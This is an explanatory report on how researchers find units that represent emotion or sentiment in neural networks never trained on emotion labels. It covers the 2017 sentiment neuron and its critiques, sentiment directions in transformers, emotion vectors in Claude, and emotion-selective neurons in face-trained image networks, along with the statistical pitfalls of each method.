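# Finding units that represent emotions in neural networks never trained on emotion labels

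## What counts as an emotion unit, and what searching without labels means

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, a photograph or a recording, into an output by passing long lists of numbers through a series of layers. It learns to do this through training, which adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights to improve the outputs. Some networks contain parts that respond to joy, anger or fear even though they were never trained to name emotions. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) described an early, well-known case, a single neuron that tracks positive and negative tone in a network trained on product reviews. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reported "emotion vectors" for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial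 language model.

Neurons and vectors are different kinds of object, so this report calls both *units*. A unit is any part of a network that a researcher examines as one thing, whether a single neuron, a set of neurons, or a weighted combination of many numbers.

### One sentence on its way through a network

Given the sentence "Her dog died today", a transformer, the now standard design for language models, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words, here one per word) and predicts what comes next. Each token starts as a list of numbers that the network looks up in a table. The running list at each token position is called the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in. The list holds a few hundred numbers in small models and can hold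 tens of thousands in large ones.

A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the stream at "died" can come to include the fact that a dog is the subject. The feed-forward part then works on each position separately. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update as a sum:

stream after layer ℓ = stream after layer ℓ−1 + attention result + feed-forward result

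After the last layer the network converts the stream at "today" into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

The feed-forward part consists of *neurons*, typically about four times as many as there are numbers in the stream. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a simple curve, and outputs one number, called its *activation* on this input at this position. If a neuron outputs 0.1 at "Her" and "dog" but 6.3 at "died", it may have something to do with grief, but it may equally have to do with death or past-tense verbs.

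A *direction*, or vector, gives a weight to every number in a layer, and its reading is the weighted sum of those numbers. Suppose the stream at "died" held only three numbers, 2, −1 and 4. A direction with the weights 0.5, 0 and 0.5 gives a reading of 0.5 × 2 + 0 × (−1) + 0.5 × 4 = 3. A researcher who believes that this direction represents sadness takes 3 as the amount of sadness at that position. She can also raise the reading to 4 by adding 1, 0 and 1 to the three numbers.

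One reason to study directions, even though neurons are simpler, is that the individual numbers in the stream have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, together with the weights that touch it, would leave the network's behavior unchanged. Neurons do have a fixed place in the architecture, but that does not give each of them a meaning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes neurons as coordinates of the architecture and features as hypotheses about the variables a model uses. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because networks store more concepts than they have neurons, along overlapping directions.

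The 2017 review network has a single layer of 4,096 neurons, whose activations it updates with each byte of text. It isn't a transformer and has no residual stream in the sense above, but the terms "neuron", "activation" and "direction" mean the same thing for it.

### Three meanings of "without emotion labels"

An *emotion label* is a tag such as "angry" that a person or a program attaches to an example. The phrase "without emotion labels" can describe how the network learned or how the researchers searched for units, and people often confuse the two.

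**The network did not train on labels.** Radford and colleagues trained theirs only to predict the next byte in more than 82 million Amazon reviews. Those reviews still contain emotional material, and Sofroniew and colleagues argue that representing a writer's emotional state probably helps with prediction, since a frustrated customer phrases things differently from a satisfied one. The absence of labels is also hard to verify for recent models. Choi and Weber (2026) examined Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, but Google and Mistral have not published the exact training mixtures for these models, so an outsider cannot rule out that they included a labelled emotion dataset.

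**The search does not use labels.** Researchers collect activations on ordinary text and let an algorithm break them into parts. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent a layer's activations with a few active features out of many. Researchers tend to use labels at the next step, because they have to work out which features concern emotion. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) used such features from a Llama and a Gemma model, but then ran 9,215 English words from 26 emotion categories through them and supplied the categories to its mapping method.

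**Researchers use emotion labels only to find or score units in a network that was never trained on them.** Choi and Weber took Reddit comments that human raters had tagged using 27 emotion labels and "neutral", and ran them through the two models without further training. They then fitted *probes*, which are classifiers that test what can be read from a network's activations.

Most published searches are of this last kind, including the one in Claude. There, the researchers asked the model to write short stories in which a character feels a given emotion, and used the emotion word in each request as the label instead of tagging existing text by hand.

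The network learns nothing from labels used in this way, but they still affect the result. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that a probe can find only concepts that the researcher has already defined well enough to collect data for. It also warns that activations contain so many numbers that a probe can easily pick up an accidental correlation. Labels can also enter through the prompt. Choi and Weber asked each model to choose the right emotion from a list and used the activations from the correct answers, so their map describes networks performing an emotion-naming task. The map might look different for networks that were just continuing a text.

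### Four things a unit may encode

When a network processes the longer sentence "Her dog died today and her neighbour is delighted", several quite different units could pass for an emotion unit.

| What the unit encodes | What it would do with this sentence |
| --- | --- |
| An outward cue (in text, a word such as "joy"; in a photograph, a smile) | A cue unit for joy responds to "delighted", and would respond just as much to "not delighted" |
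| The general concept of an emotion | A sadness unit responds at "died", although no word in the sentence names sadness |
| The emotion of a person described | Grief becomes active when the text returns to the woman, glee when it returns to the neighbour |
| A state that drives the network's own output | The unit is active just before the reply, and the reply changes in tone or content if someone alters it |

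Sofroniew and colleagues found signs of all four in one network, often at different depths. In early layers, the vector for an emotion responded about equally to "feeling" and "not feeling" that emotion, as a cue unit would. In late layers, the response to "not feeling" it fell almost to zero. The "terrified" vector also responded more strongly in late layers to a message from someone who feels great after taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol than to the same message with a dose of 1,000. Only the dose changed, so emotional words can't explain the difference. When a text described two people with different emotions and later referred back to one of them, the vector for that person's emotion became active again, also in the later layers.

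They use the term "functional emotions" for the last row of the table. Internal representations of emotion concepts produce these patterns of expression and behaviour, which are modelled on those of a human under the influence of an emotion. They state that this implies nothing about subjective experience. Human emotion includes bodily changes and felt experience as well as concepts and behaviour, and none of the four rows amounts to a feeling.

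Definitions in the literature often don't specify which kind of unit they mean. *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* (2026) defines emotion neurons as neurons that respond selectively to specific emotions, and traces the idea to Radford. A neuron that detects the word "furious" would fit this definition, but the original sentiment neuron arguably would not, because it separates good from bad rather than singling out a specific emotion.

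### Categories, or valence and arousal

That last difficulty comes from psychology, which commonly describes emotions in two ways. Discrete theories treat them as separate kinds. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) cites the best-known list, Paul Ekman's six basic emotions: anger, surprise, disgust, enjoyment, fear and sadness. Continuous theories place every emotion on a few scales, usually *valence* (how pleasant it is) and *arousal* (how intense it is). Emory University's *How the Brain Charts Emotion in a Map-like Way* compares these two scales to longitude and latitude on a mental map. Anger and fear are close together on that map because both are unpleasant and intense.

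The two descriptions can coexist. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, follow the psychologist James Russell, for whom valence and arousal describe a background state that becomes a particular emotion once a person attributes it to a cause and names it. But the description a search starts from limits what it can find. A search by category yields a unit for each label and nothing for emotions missing from the list, while a search along the two axes will struggle to separate anger from fear.

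For each of 27 emotion labels, Sun and colleagues averaged the activations of Llama 3.1-8B over comments with that label and subtracted the average for neutral comments. They then looked for the main axes along which the 27 resulting directions differ. The first axis alone had a correlation of up to 0.89 with valence ratings (1 would be a perfect match), while no single axis exceeded 0.54 for arousal. Combining several axes raised the figures to 0.97 and 0.87, but with only 27 emotions to fit, extra axes improve the match almost automatically. In a harder test on 44,728 English words that people had rated, the correlation peaked at 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. Sun and colleagues attribute the low arousal figure partly to the use of isolated words, which lack the situation that intensity depends on.

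So a search for one unit has a fair chance of finding valence but will probably miss arousal, which may be part of why the first famous discovery was a neuron for good and bad. The two axes also don't account for all the differences between emotions. Choi and Weber measured how well a probe could tell each pair of emotions apart, treated that as a distance, and reduced the distances to a two-dimensional map. The map agreed with human valence and arousal ratings better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. But the distances in Gemma varied along about 17 dimensions. Choi and Weber suspect that much of this variation is noise, but a two-axis search would discard any part that is real.

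### What it takes to show that a unit encodes an emotion

The evidence comes in four steps, each of which excludes an explanation that the one before it leaves standing.

**The unit responds.** Researchers usually begin with *top-activating examples*, the inputs in a dataset on which the unit responds most strongly. For image networks they may also use *feature visualization*, which constructs an input by optimisation to maximise the unit's response. A strong response to angry text shows little more than that the unit is active on such text. Sharkey and colleagues recount a study of the language model BERT in which people gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. Even directions chosen at random often yield examples that seem to share a theme.

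**It responds selectively.** *Selectivity* is how much more strongly a unit responds to one category than to the others. A selective response helps rule out the possibility that the unit tracks something common to all emotional inputs, such as exclamation marks. This test depends on which other categories are included. If the only comparison is neutral text, a unit for unpleasantness in general can look like a unit for anger. Sofroniew and colleagues reduced this problem by subtracting the average over all their emotions from each emotion's vector, which removes what the emotions share.

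**It generalises to new kinds of input.** A selective unit may be responding to a quirk of one dataset, such as the swear words in its angry examples. Testing for this requires a different type of input, because new examples of the same type would share the quirk. In one of the Claude experiments, researchers looking for a lasting emotional state in a speaker trained a probe on dialogues in which characters showed, hid or never mentioned their emotions. On held-out dialogues, the probe identified the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue; chance is about 7%. But on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest readings had little visible emotional content. The researchers concluded that the probe had probably fitted peculiarities of its training dialogues.

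**Changing the unit changes behaviour in the expected way.** A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, so only an intervention can show that the network uses it. *Ablation* switches a unit off or fixes it at a neutral value, and *steering* raises or lowers its activation while the network runs. Damage almost anywhere can impair a network, so the effect must also be specific to the emotion. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that switching off the neurons for one emotion hurt recognition of that emotion much more than recognition of the others.

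What an intervention shows depends on what the researchers measure afterward. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025), switching off the two to four top-ranked neurons in each layer sharply lowered an emotion score, and switching off as many as 128 lowered it little further. That score measures activity along an emotion direction inside the network, so the result shows that a few neurons contribute to that direction, but not how the text changes. Sun and colleagues scored the text itself, using a separate program, and found that pushing Llama along the valence axis raised the pleasantness of its answers by 0.75 or lowered it by 0.73 on a five-point scale.

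Even this could be a change of vocabulary. Evidence for a state that drives behaviour has to come from something other than emotional wording, such as a choice. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between pairs of activities while they steered with emotion vectors on the words describing some of the activities. Claude chose those activities more often with the "blissful" vector and less often with the "hostile" one.

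## The sentiment neuron in a network trained on product reviews

Radford and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that only predicts text would learn anything about sentiment, meaning whether a text is favourable or unfavourable. They came across the sentiment neuron while inspecting a classifier.

### Predicting the next byte

Their network is recurrent, a design older than the transformer. It retains information about the text so far only in the values of its 4,096 neurons. After each byte (about one character of English), it updates these values and outputs a probability for every possible next byte. The network is a multiplicative LSTM, which has gates that control how much of each neuron's value carries over from one step to the next.

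The network trained for one pass over 38 billion bytes of Amazon reviews, which took about a month on four graphics processors. Its final score was 1.12 bits per byte, about what a network would get if it always gave the correct byte a probability of 46%.

Tracking sentiment helps with this task, just as tracking a writer's emotion does. After "The strap broke on day two and I am very d", a network that has tracked the complaint can put more probability on "disappointed" than on "delighted". Radford and colleagues think this is a likely reason the network learned sentiment. Their interest in sentiment also played a part. They suspected that an earlier text-predicting network had done badly on reviews because it was trained on novels, so they chose a corpus close to the texts they planned to test on.

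### How a penalty on weights led to one neuron

To classify a review, they ran it through the trained network and kept the 4,096 values left at the end, squeezed into the range from −1 to 1. They then fitted a probe, in this case a logistic regression, which gives each neuron a weight, adds up the weighted values and converts the total into a probability that the review is positive. In its standard form, the probe they used chooses its weights w and a constant b so as to minimise

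Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

Here hᵢ is the list of final values for review i, and yᵢ is its label, +1 for positive and −1 for negative. The first sum is small when the probe classifies the reviews correctly and with high confidence. The second sum is the L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The more common L2 penalty adds up their squares instead.

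A small example shows why an L1 penalty favours few neurons. Suppose neuron A ends at 0.8 after every positive review and −0.8 after every negative one, neuron B ends at 0.4 and −0.4, and the probe needs a total of 1.6 on a positive review. A can produce this total alone with a weight of 2, which gives an L1 penalty of 2. B needs twice the weight for the same effect, so using B for any part of the total raises the penalty, and the best solution gives B a weight of exactly zero. An L2 penalty squares the weights, which penalises one large weight more heavily, so the best solution uses both neurons, with weights of 1.6 for A and 0.8 for B. B separates the reviews as perfectly as A does, and gets zero weight under L1 only because it needs a larger weight to contribute the same amount.

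Radford and colleagues chose L1 because it worked better when they had very few labelled examples. They cite a 2004 result by the computer scientist Andrew Ng that L1 needs fewer examples when most inputs are irrelevant, as most neurons in a text predictor probably are to sentiment. OpenAI's post about the work, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), reports that the fitted probe used "surprisingly few" of the neurons. When the researchers compared how much each neuron contributed on several datasets, one neuron stood out. They plotted its final values on IMDB film reviews and got two separate humps, one for negative reviews and one for positive.

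The researchers trained the network without sentiment labels. They used labels only afterward, to fit the probe and to choose the threshold that separates the two humps.

With that threshold, the single neuron classified 92.30% of the IMDB test reviews correctly, while a probe on all 4,096 neurons reached 92.88%. Radford and colleagues concluded that almost everything the network retains about sentiment is stored in one neuron. Their results with few labels fit this conclusion, since a probe needs little data if it only has to find one good neuron. On single sentences from film reviews, 11 labelled examples were enough to match a network other researchers had trained on 6,920. On restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples, and using ten thousand times as many added little more than one percentage point.

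### Fixing the neuron while the network writes

A text predictor can write by repeatedly choosing the next byte according to its own predicted probabilities. Radford and colleagues had the network write reviews with the sentiment neuron fixed at 1 or −1. It praised trousers and hammocks when the neuron was at 1, and complained about broken products and wasted money when it was at −1, though some of the negative reviews also contained compliments. The researchers suggest this may be because the training data has more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

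Fixing the neuron's value while the network generates text is an early example of steering, and it shows that the neuron affects what the network writes. But "Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" includes samples of this text without scoring them, and it doesn't report the effect of fixing other neurons in the same way. So we can't tell from this test how much of the network's tone depends on this neuron.

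It is also unclear why a single neuron corresponds so closely to sentiment. Radford and colleagues suggest that the gates, which act on each neuron's value separately, might lead the network to represent a concept in a single neuron.

### A readable neuron or the only one

The claim that the information sits in one neuron rests on the small gap between 92.30% for that neuron alone and 92.88% for all the neurons together. The gap would be small if the other 4,095 neurons contained no information about sentiment, but also if they contained the same information as the sentiment neuron. Telling these cases apart requires testing the other neurons without the sentiment neuron.

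In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) used the original network's weights and trained new probes on four sets of reviews. The probes used all the neurons, all but the sentiment neuron, or the sentiment neuron alone.

| Test set | All neurons | Sentiment neuron deleted | Sentiment neuron only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (single sentences about films) | 91.76% | 91.87% | 88.52% |
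| Rotten Tomatoes (short film reviews) | 87.52% | 86.96% | 84.52% |
| Customer reviews | 91.38% | 90.72% | 88.33% |
| IMDB (full-length film reviews) | 92.28% | 91.77% | 91.46% |

Deleting the sentiment neuron lowered performance by at most 0.66 points, and on one dataset it did not lower performance at all. The neuron alone did worse than all the other neurons together on every dataset. It came closest on IMDB, the source of the 2017 comparison. On the shorter texts, it trailed the full set of neurons by about three points.

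They also trained a probe on 100 randomly chosen neurons, and repeated this 1,000 times with new random draws. Most of these probes beat the sentiment neuron. The comparison somewhat favors the random groups, because a probe can combine 100 weak signals into a strong one, and it's still remarkable that a single neuron performs so close to all 4,096. But some other individual neurons also rivalled it. Sentiment could therefore be read from many parts of the network, and the L1 probe had selected the most convenient one.

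The neuron is reproducible. When Donnelly and Roegiest trained their own copy of the network, a strongly predictive neuron appeared again, with its sign reversed. One had also appeared in an earlier reproduction by the chip company Nvidia. Donnelly and Roegiest's results therefore undermine only the claim that this neuron alone represents sentiment.

Their deletion test is also limited because they removed the neuron from the probe's inputs only after the network had processed the review. In a recurrent network, each neuron's next value depends on the previous values of all the others, so the remaining neurons may contain sentiment information partly because the sentiment neuron influenced them earlier. Holding that neuron at a neutral value while the network processes the review, then testing the others, would settle this, but neither paper reports that experiment.

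Donnelly and Roegiest also appended the word "Wonderful" to every test sentence from the Stanford set, which lowered the accuracy of the probe on all neurons from 91.76% to 52.17%, close to chance. Appending "Terrible" lowered it to 72.16%. One extra word hardly affected accuracy on the long IMDB reviews, but ten lowered it to about 50%. The effect almost disappeared when they averaged each neuron's values over the whole text instead of using the final values. The final values therefore depend heavily on the end of the text and can reflect a single word more than the review's overall sentiment.

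The redundancy problem also appears in newer networks. *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* reports that setting the selected emotion neurons of Llama-3.1-8B to zero raised recognition accuracy for five of six emotions. Its authors suspect that other pathways take over.

### From a neuron to a direction

Transformers don't carry a list of neuron values from one word to the next, so researchers had to search the residual stream instead. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for a direction representing sentiment in the residual streams of GPT-2 and Pythia, which are small open models. They built artificial reviews such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it", swapped in positive or negative adjectives, and recorded the stream at the adjective.

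They derived a direction in several ways. The simplest was to subtract the average for negative adjectives from the average for positive ones. Another was to have a clustering algorithm split 60 unlabelled adjectives into two groups and take the line between the groups' centres. A third, distributed alignment search, looks for the direction whose value, when swapped between a positive and a negative text, most changes the model's answer. In Pythia's first layer these directions largely agreed. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024), the version of the paper published a year later, reports looser agreement elsewhere. In StableLM-3B, clustering and alignment search gave directions with a cosine similarity of only 0.30, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

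None of these directions put most of its weight on a few of the stream's numbers, so the stream has no counterpart to the 2017 neuron. The feed-forward layers could still contain a sentiment neuron, but Tigges and colleagues mostly left those layers for later work.

The direction responds to context as well as individual words. In GPT-2, the sentiment measured along it at "fail" in "You never fail" starts out negative and turns positive after a few layers. The clustering direction showed this kind of reversal in 26 of 27 test phrases with negation.

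For the ablation test they used Pythia-2.8b and sentences from the Stanford set that the model already classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. If v is the sentiment direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the stream at some position, the amount of sentiment there is h·v. The ablation replaces this amount with its average m over the dataset and leaves everything else alone:

h′ = h − (h·v)v + m·v

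Doing this at every position in every layer reduced accuracy to 62%. Chance is 50%, so the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, which is the 76% reported in the 2023 abstract. Removing random directions instead reduced accuracy by less than one point. On full IMDB reviews, the original intervention reduced accuracy from 100% to 57%.

Unlike Donnelly and Roegiest, Tigges and colleagues intervened inside the running network and measured its own answers, without training a new probe to make up for the loss, so their experiment tests what the network uses. However, their strongest results depend on alignment search, which selects a direction for its effect on answers. Swapping the value along that direction between positive and negative film phrases flipped the answer 53.5% of the time, compared with 14.8% for the clustering direction and 0.6% for a random one.

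### Sentiment stored at commas

When Tigges and colleagues ablated the sentiment direction only at commas, which have no sentiment of their own, accuracy on the Stanford sentences fell to 82%. This drop was nearly half as large as the one from ablating the direction everywhere. Replacing the entire residual stream at commas with its average value at commas lowered accuracy only slightly more, to 81%, so almost everything the commas contributed to this task lay along the sentiment direction.

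The researchers examined the mechanism with short stories in which one person loves parties, another hates them, and the model has to predict how one of them feels about an invitation. Replacing the information that attention draws from the phrases about liking or hating parties with its opposite, while leaving the information at the punctuation unchanged, shifted the model's preference between "excited" and "nervous" by 38%. Swapping only the information at the punctuation shifted it by 37%, and swapping everything shifted it by 75%. Punctuation became more important when they inserted irrelevant text after each phrase, and with 22 extra tokens it mattered slightly more than the phrases themselves.

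Tigges and colleagues use the term "summarization" for how a model gathers the sentiment of a clause at one position, such as a full stop, where later parts of the computation collect it. OpenAI had noticed something similar in the review network. In a sentence ending "got lost in the film", the sentiment neuron's value dropped at "lost" and dropped further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" is neutral. An emotion unit may therefore be most informative at a full stop, and a strong reading there doesn't mean the unit detects full stops.

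### What the 2026 studies confirm and revise

Researchers continue to find a sentiment direction in newer models. Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, found one without using positive and negative labels. He collected about 50 short passages for each of eight emotions and a neutral category, averaged the activations within each category, and took the axis along which the nine averages differ most. Removing this axis as the models ran lowered sentiment accuracy on sentences about films by 5.5 points in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 15.8 in Qwen3-1.7B and 37.2 in Qwen3-8B, leaving Qwen3-8B no better than chance. The Llama model kept most of its accuracy, so it must have other ways of identifying sentiment.

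Radwan could steer Llama and Mistral models by adding the axis during generation, but not Qwen or Gemma models. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) did steer two small Qwen models, using a direction derived from good news. Subtracting it shifted more than 80% of neutral prompts towards the negative. The two studies used different directions and models, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but they suggest that a failed attempt at steering is weak evidence that a model can't be steered.

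Radwan, like Tigges and colleagues, compared removing the sentiment direction with removing random ones, which did almost no harm. That comparison may be too easy, because a random direction in a stream of thousands of numbers usually captures very little of the activation, so removing it hardly changes anything. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, therefore matched the size of the change. They derived eight emotion directions from labelled Reddit comments and removed the space these span from one layer of each of two small Qwen2.5 models, scaling the removal to disturb the stream about as much as removing a random space did. On tweets, removing the emotion space lowered scores by 2.39 and 1.10 points more than removing the random one. On film sentences, the difference was about 0.6 points and not statistically significant.

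A probe given only the eight emotion readings classified tweets as positive or negative with about 90% accuracy, but this information apparently had little effect on the models' own answers at that layer. However, scaling the removal down to the size of a random one can leave much of the emotion information in place. The result therefore casts doubt on large claims based on unmatched controls, but it doesn't show that the directions are unimportant.

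A single shared direction accounts for only part of the difference between positive and negative texts. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) wrote positive and negative versions of 221 everyday events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation, in four tones and for four audiences. They subtracted the activations for each negative version from those for the matching positive one. Averaged over many events, these differences pointed in almost the same direction whatever the tone or audience, with a median cosine similarity above 0.95 in Llama, Mistral and Gemma. But for individual pairs, removing the shared direction left 83% to 91% of the difference's length.

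Part of this remainder must come from the facts, since a clear notice and a confusing one are different events, but part of it depended systematically on tone and audience. When Du and colleagues steered Llama with the tone components, the text sounded different, but 98.7% of the outputs kept the requested sentiment. So the single direction describes what positive texts have in common well, but misses much of what changes when a particular text turns from positive to negative.

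### What one scale leaves out

A furious product review about a broken strap and a sad one about a lost keepsake can get the same low reading from a sentiment neuron. Khan and colleagues' valence direction shows how this happens. They averaged the directions for joy, love, excitement and gratitude, and subtracted the average for sadness, anger, fear and disgust. The four negative emotions have equal weight, and the resulting scale does not distinguish which of them made a text negative.

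Valence, the scale from negative to positive, is not always the most prominent difference between emotions. When Radwan applied his method to a network that processes recordings of brain activity, joy and fear were on the same side of the main axis, apparently because both are intense. He had to use positive and negative labels to get a valence axis in that network.

Choi and Weber steered a model with probe directions for joy and anger, and three human raters agreed completely on which outputs were positive and which were negative. But ratings of valence alone aren't enough to tell whether the anger direction produced anger. That direction also made the text much less coherent and filled it with profanity, and Choi and Weber suspect that it captured negative intensity.

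Sentiment also covers judgements that involve hardly any emotion. One text the 2017 network generated with its neuron held at 1 begins "This product does what it is supposed to", which is favourable but not joyful. Radford and colleagues fitted their sentiment probes to labels for good and bad, so it is unknown whether the network also had a neuron for anger or disappointment.

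## Emotion-selective units in networks trained on objects and faces

To find a neuron for a specific emotion such as anger, researchers have to compare several emotions. Those who study image networks do this with a test that neuroscientists use on brain cells. They show the network photographs from different emotion categories, record how strongly each neuron responds, and keep the neurons whose responses depend on the category. They can test every neuron in the network, rather than the small sample of cells a neuroscientist can record from, but when they test 100,000 neurons, many will seem to prefer one emotion by chance.

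### Testing one neuron at a time

The networks in these studies are mostly convolutional. Each layer slides a set of small filters over the image, and each filter responds to one pattern wherever it occurs. A neuron's activation is the response of one filter at one position. VGG-16, a standard design, has 13 such layers, followed by three that combine information from the whole image. Its last convolutional layer applies 512 filters at each of 196 positions, giving 100,352 neurons.

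Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Emerged human-like facial expression representation in a deep convolutional neural network*, compared three networks with almost identical architectures. One had learned to identify 2,622 people from more than two million face photographs, another had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 object categories, and the third was untrained, with random weights. The researchers showed each network 624 photographs of 104 people, each posing anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise.

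For every neuron in the last convolutional layer, they ran a two-way analysis of variance. This test splits the neuron's response to a photograph into parts:

response = overall average + effect of the expression + effect of the person + remainder

It then compares the variation due to expression with the variation left over:

F = (variation due to expression ÷ 5) / (remaining variation ÷ 515)

The divisors adjust for the numbers of expressions and people. The P value is the probability of getting an F at least this large if expression has no effect on the neuron. Zhou and colleagues kept a neuron if its P value was at most 0.01 for expression and above 0.01 for the person.

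To find out which expression a selected neuron prefers, they calculated a tuning value for each expression k:

tuning value = (average response to k − average response to all images) / standard deviation of all responses

Suppose a neuron's average response is 2.0 over all the photographs and 2.4 over the fearful ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its tuning value for fear is 0.8. If this is the highest of its six tuning values, the neuron counts as a fear neuron.

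The identity rule excludes neurons that respond to a particular person's face, including any that also respond to expression. There may be many neurons that respond to both. *Challenging the Classical View* (2023) describes networks that learned to represent expressions when trained only on identity, and others that learned to represent identity when trained only on expressions.

### How many neurons would pass by chance

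At a threshold of 0.01, about 1,000 of the 100,352 neurons would pass the expression test even if expression affected none of them. Zhou and colleagues selected 1,259 neurons in the face-trained network, 835 in the object-trained one and 644 in the untrained one.

They describe no correction for the number of tests. The simplest one, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so a neuron would need a P value below about one in ten million. This is strict enough to reject many neurons with a real but modest preference, and researchers often use milder corrections that limit the share of false positives among the selected neurons.

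The number of false positives is at most roughly 1,000, because the identity rule removes some of them and a neuron that outputs zero for every photograph can't pass. Zhou and colleagues could have measured the number by shuffling the expression labels and repeating the selection, but they describe shuffling only for a later test of classification accuracy. The counts alone therefore don't show that the object-trained and untrained networks have any neurons tuned to expression.

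Results on new photographs are better evidence. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to read the six expressions from the selected neurons, then tested it on posed photographs of 67 other people. With the face-trained network, it got 67.91% right, compared with 73.47% for human participants and 16.67% for guessing. The classifier and the human participants both did worse on 4,800 photographs of real-life expressions, of which the humans got 46.76% right.

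| Network | Neurons selected | Accuracy on real-life faces | Correlation of its errors with human errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained to identify people | 1,259 (1.25%) | 29.56% | 0.27 |
| Trained to recognise objects | 835 (0.83%) | 23.33% | −0.002 |
| Untrained | 644 (0.64%) | 21.60% | 0.02 |

Training on faces improved performance by about eight percentage points over random weights, while training on objects improved it by less than two. Only the face-trained network made mistakes similar to people's. On the posed photographs, for instance, both the network and the human participants often mistook disgust for anger.

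A network with random weights can do better than chance because a smile changes the edges in the lower half of a face, and among thousands of random filters, some will respond to those edges more than to others. Similarly, *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2022) reports units selective for object categories in a randomly weighted AlexNet, an older and simpler image network. Selective units are therefore not evidence that a network has learned anything about a category, and any claim about learning has to rest on the difference from an untrained network.

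Zhou and colleagues' classifier combines hundreds of neurons, and a random group of that size from the face-trained network might also classify expressions well, as Donnelly and Roegiest's random groups did with sentiment. Zhou and colleagues compared the selected neurons across networks, but not with equally many unselected neurons from the same network.

### Faces between two expressions

When people look at a series of faces that changes gradually from happy to angry, they tend to see happy faces up to some point and angry ones after it. Psychologists call this categorical perception. Zhou and colleagues tested for it using seven pairs of expressions, such as happiness and anger or disgust and fear, with 199 intermediate steps between each pair. They trained a classifier on the pure expressions, using neurons that preferred one or the other, then recorded how often it chose each expression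 at every step.

In the face-trained network, all seven curves were S-shaped, changing suddenly near the boundary. In the other two networks, the curves were closer to straight lines. Zhou and colleagues conclude that experience with faces is necessary for human-like perception of expressions, and that general visual experience or the architecture alone captures only gradual physical changes.

However, a network could produce the S shape without dividing expressions into categories. Suppose a classifier's score rises steadily from −1 for a happy face to +1 for an angry one, and the classifier chooses "angry" whenever the score is above zero. If differences between individual faces shift the score by at most 0.2 in either direction, every face will switch from happy to angry between the 40% and 60% steps, and the curve over all faces will be S-shaped. If they shift it by up to 1, the switches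 will be spread over the whole series and the curve will be nearly straight. A steeper curve could therefore mean only that the network has clearer information about expression.

A stricter test would measure whether activations differ more between two faces on opposite sides of the boundary than between two faces equally far apart on the same side. The published curves show only which expression the classifier chose.

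### Pleasant and unpleasant scenes

Photographs can be emotional without showing a posed face. In *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks Trained to Recognize Visual Objects*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2024) used two collections of pictures that psychologists use to evoke emotions, the International Affective Picture System (IAPS) and the Nencki Affective Picture System (NAPS). They used people's ratings of each picture's pleasantness, from 1 to 9, to divide the pictures into unpleasant, neutral and pleasant, with boundaries around 4.3 and 6.0. They removed pictures they couldn't place with confidence, which left 1,027 from IAPS and 1,110 from NAPS.

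They showed the pictures to a VGG-16 network trained on 1.2 million photographs of objects. They averaged each filter's response over all positions in the picture and treated the whole filter as one unit, which they call a neuron. The last convolutional layer therefore has 512 units instead of 100,352.

Their selectivity index doesn't involve a significance test. For each category it measures the gap between the average response to that category and the average response to the other two, relative to how widely the responses vary:

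d′(pleasant) = (pleasant average − mean of the neutral and unpleasant averages) / spread of the responses

A filter's preferred category is the one with the largest d′, and that d′ is the filter's selectivity index. The three gaps add up to zero, so unless all are zero, at least one is positive and the filter gets a preference, however weak. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and discard the 20% of filters with the lowest index values. They then keep only filters with the same preference in both picture collections.

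These rules are lenient. About 21% of filters (0.8 × 0.8 × ⅓) would pass even if preferences were spread evenly over the three categories and were unrelated between the two collections. Liu and colleagues therefore compare the number that passed with the overlap between two random sets of filters. The number that passed was higher in every layer, by a larger margin in deep layers. They graph the counts but do not give the overall share of filters that passed.

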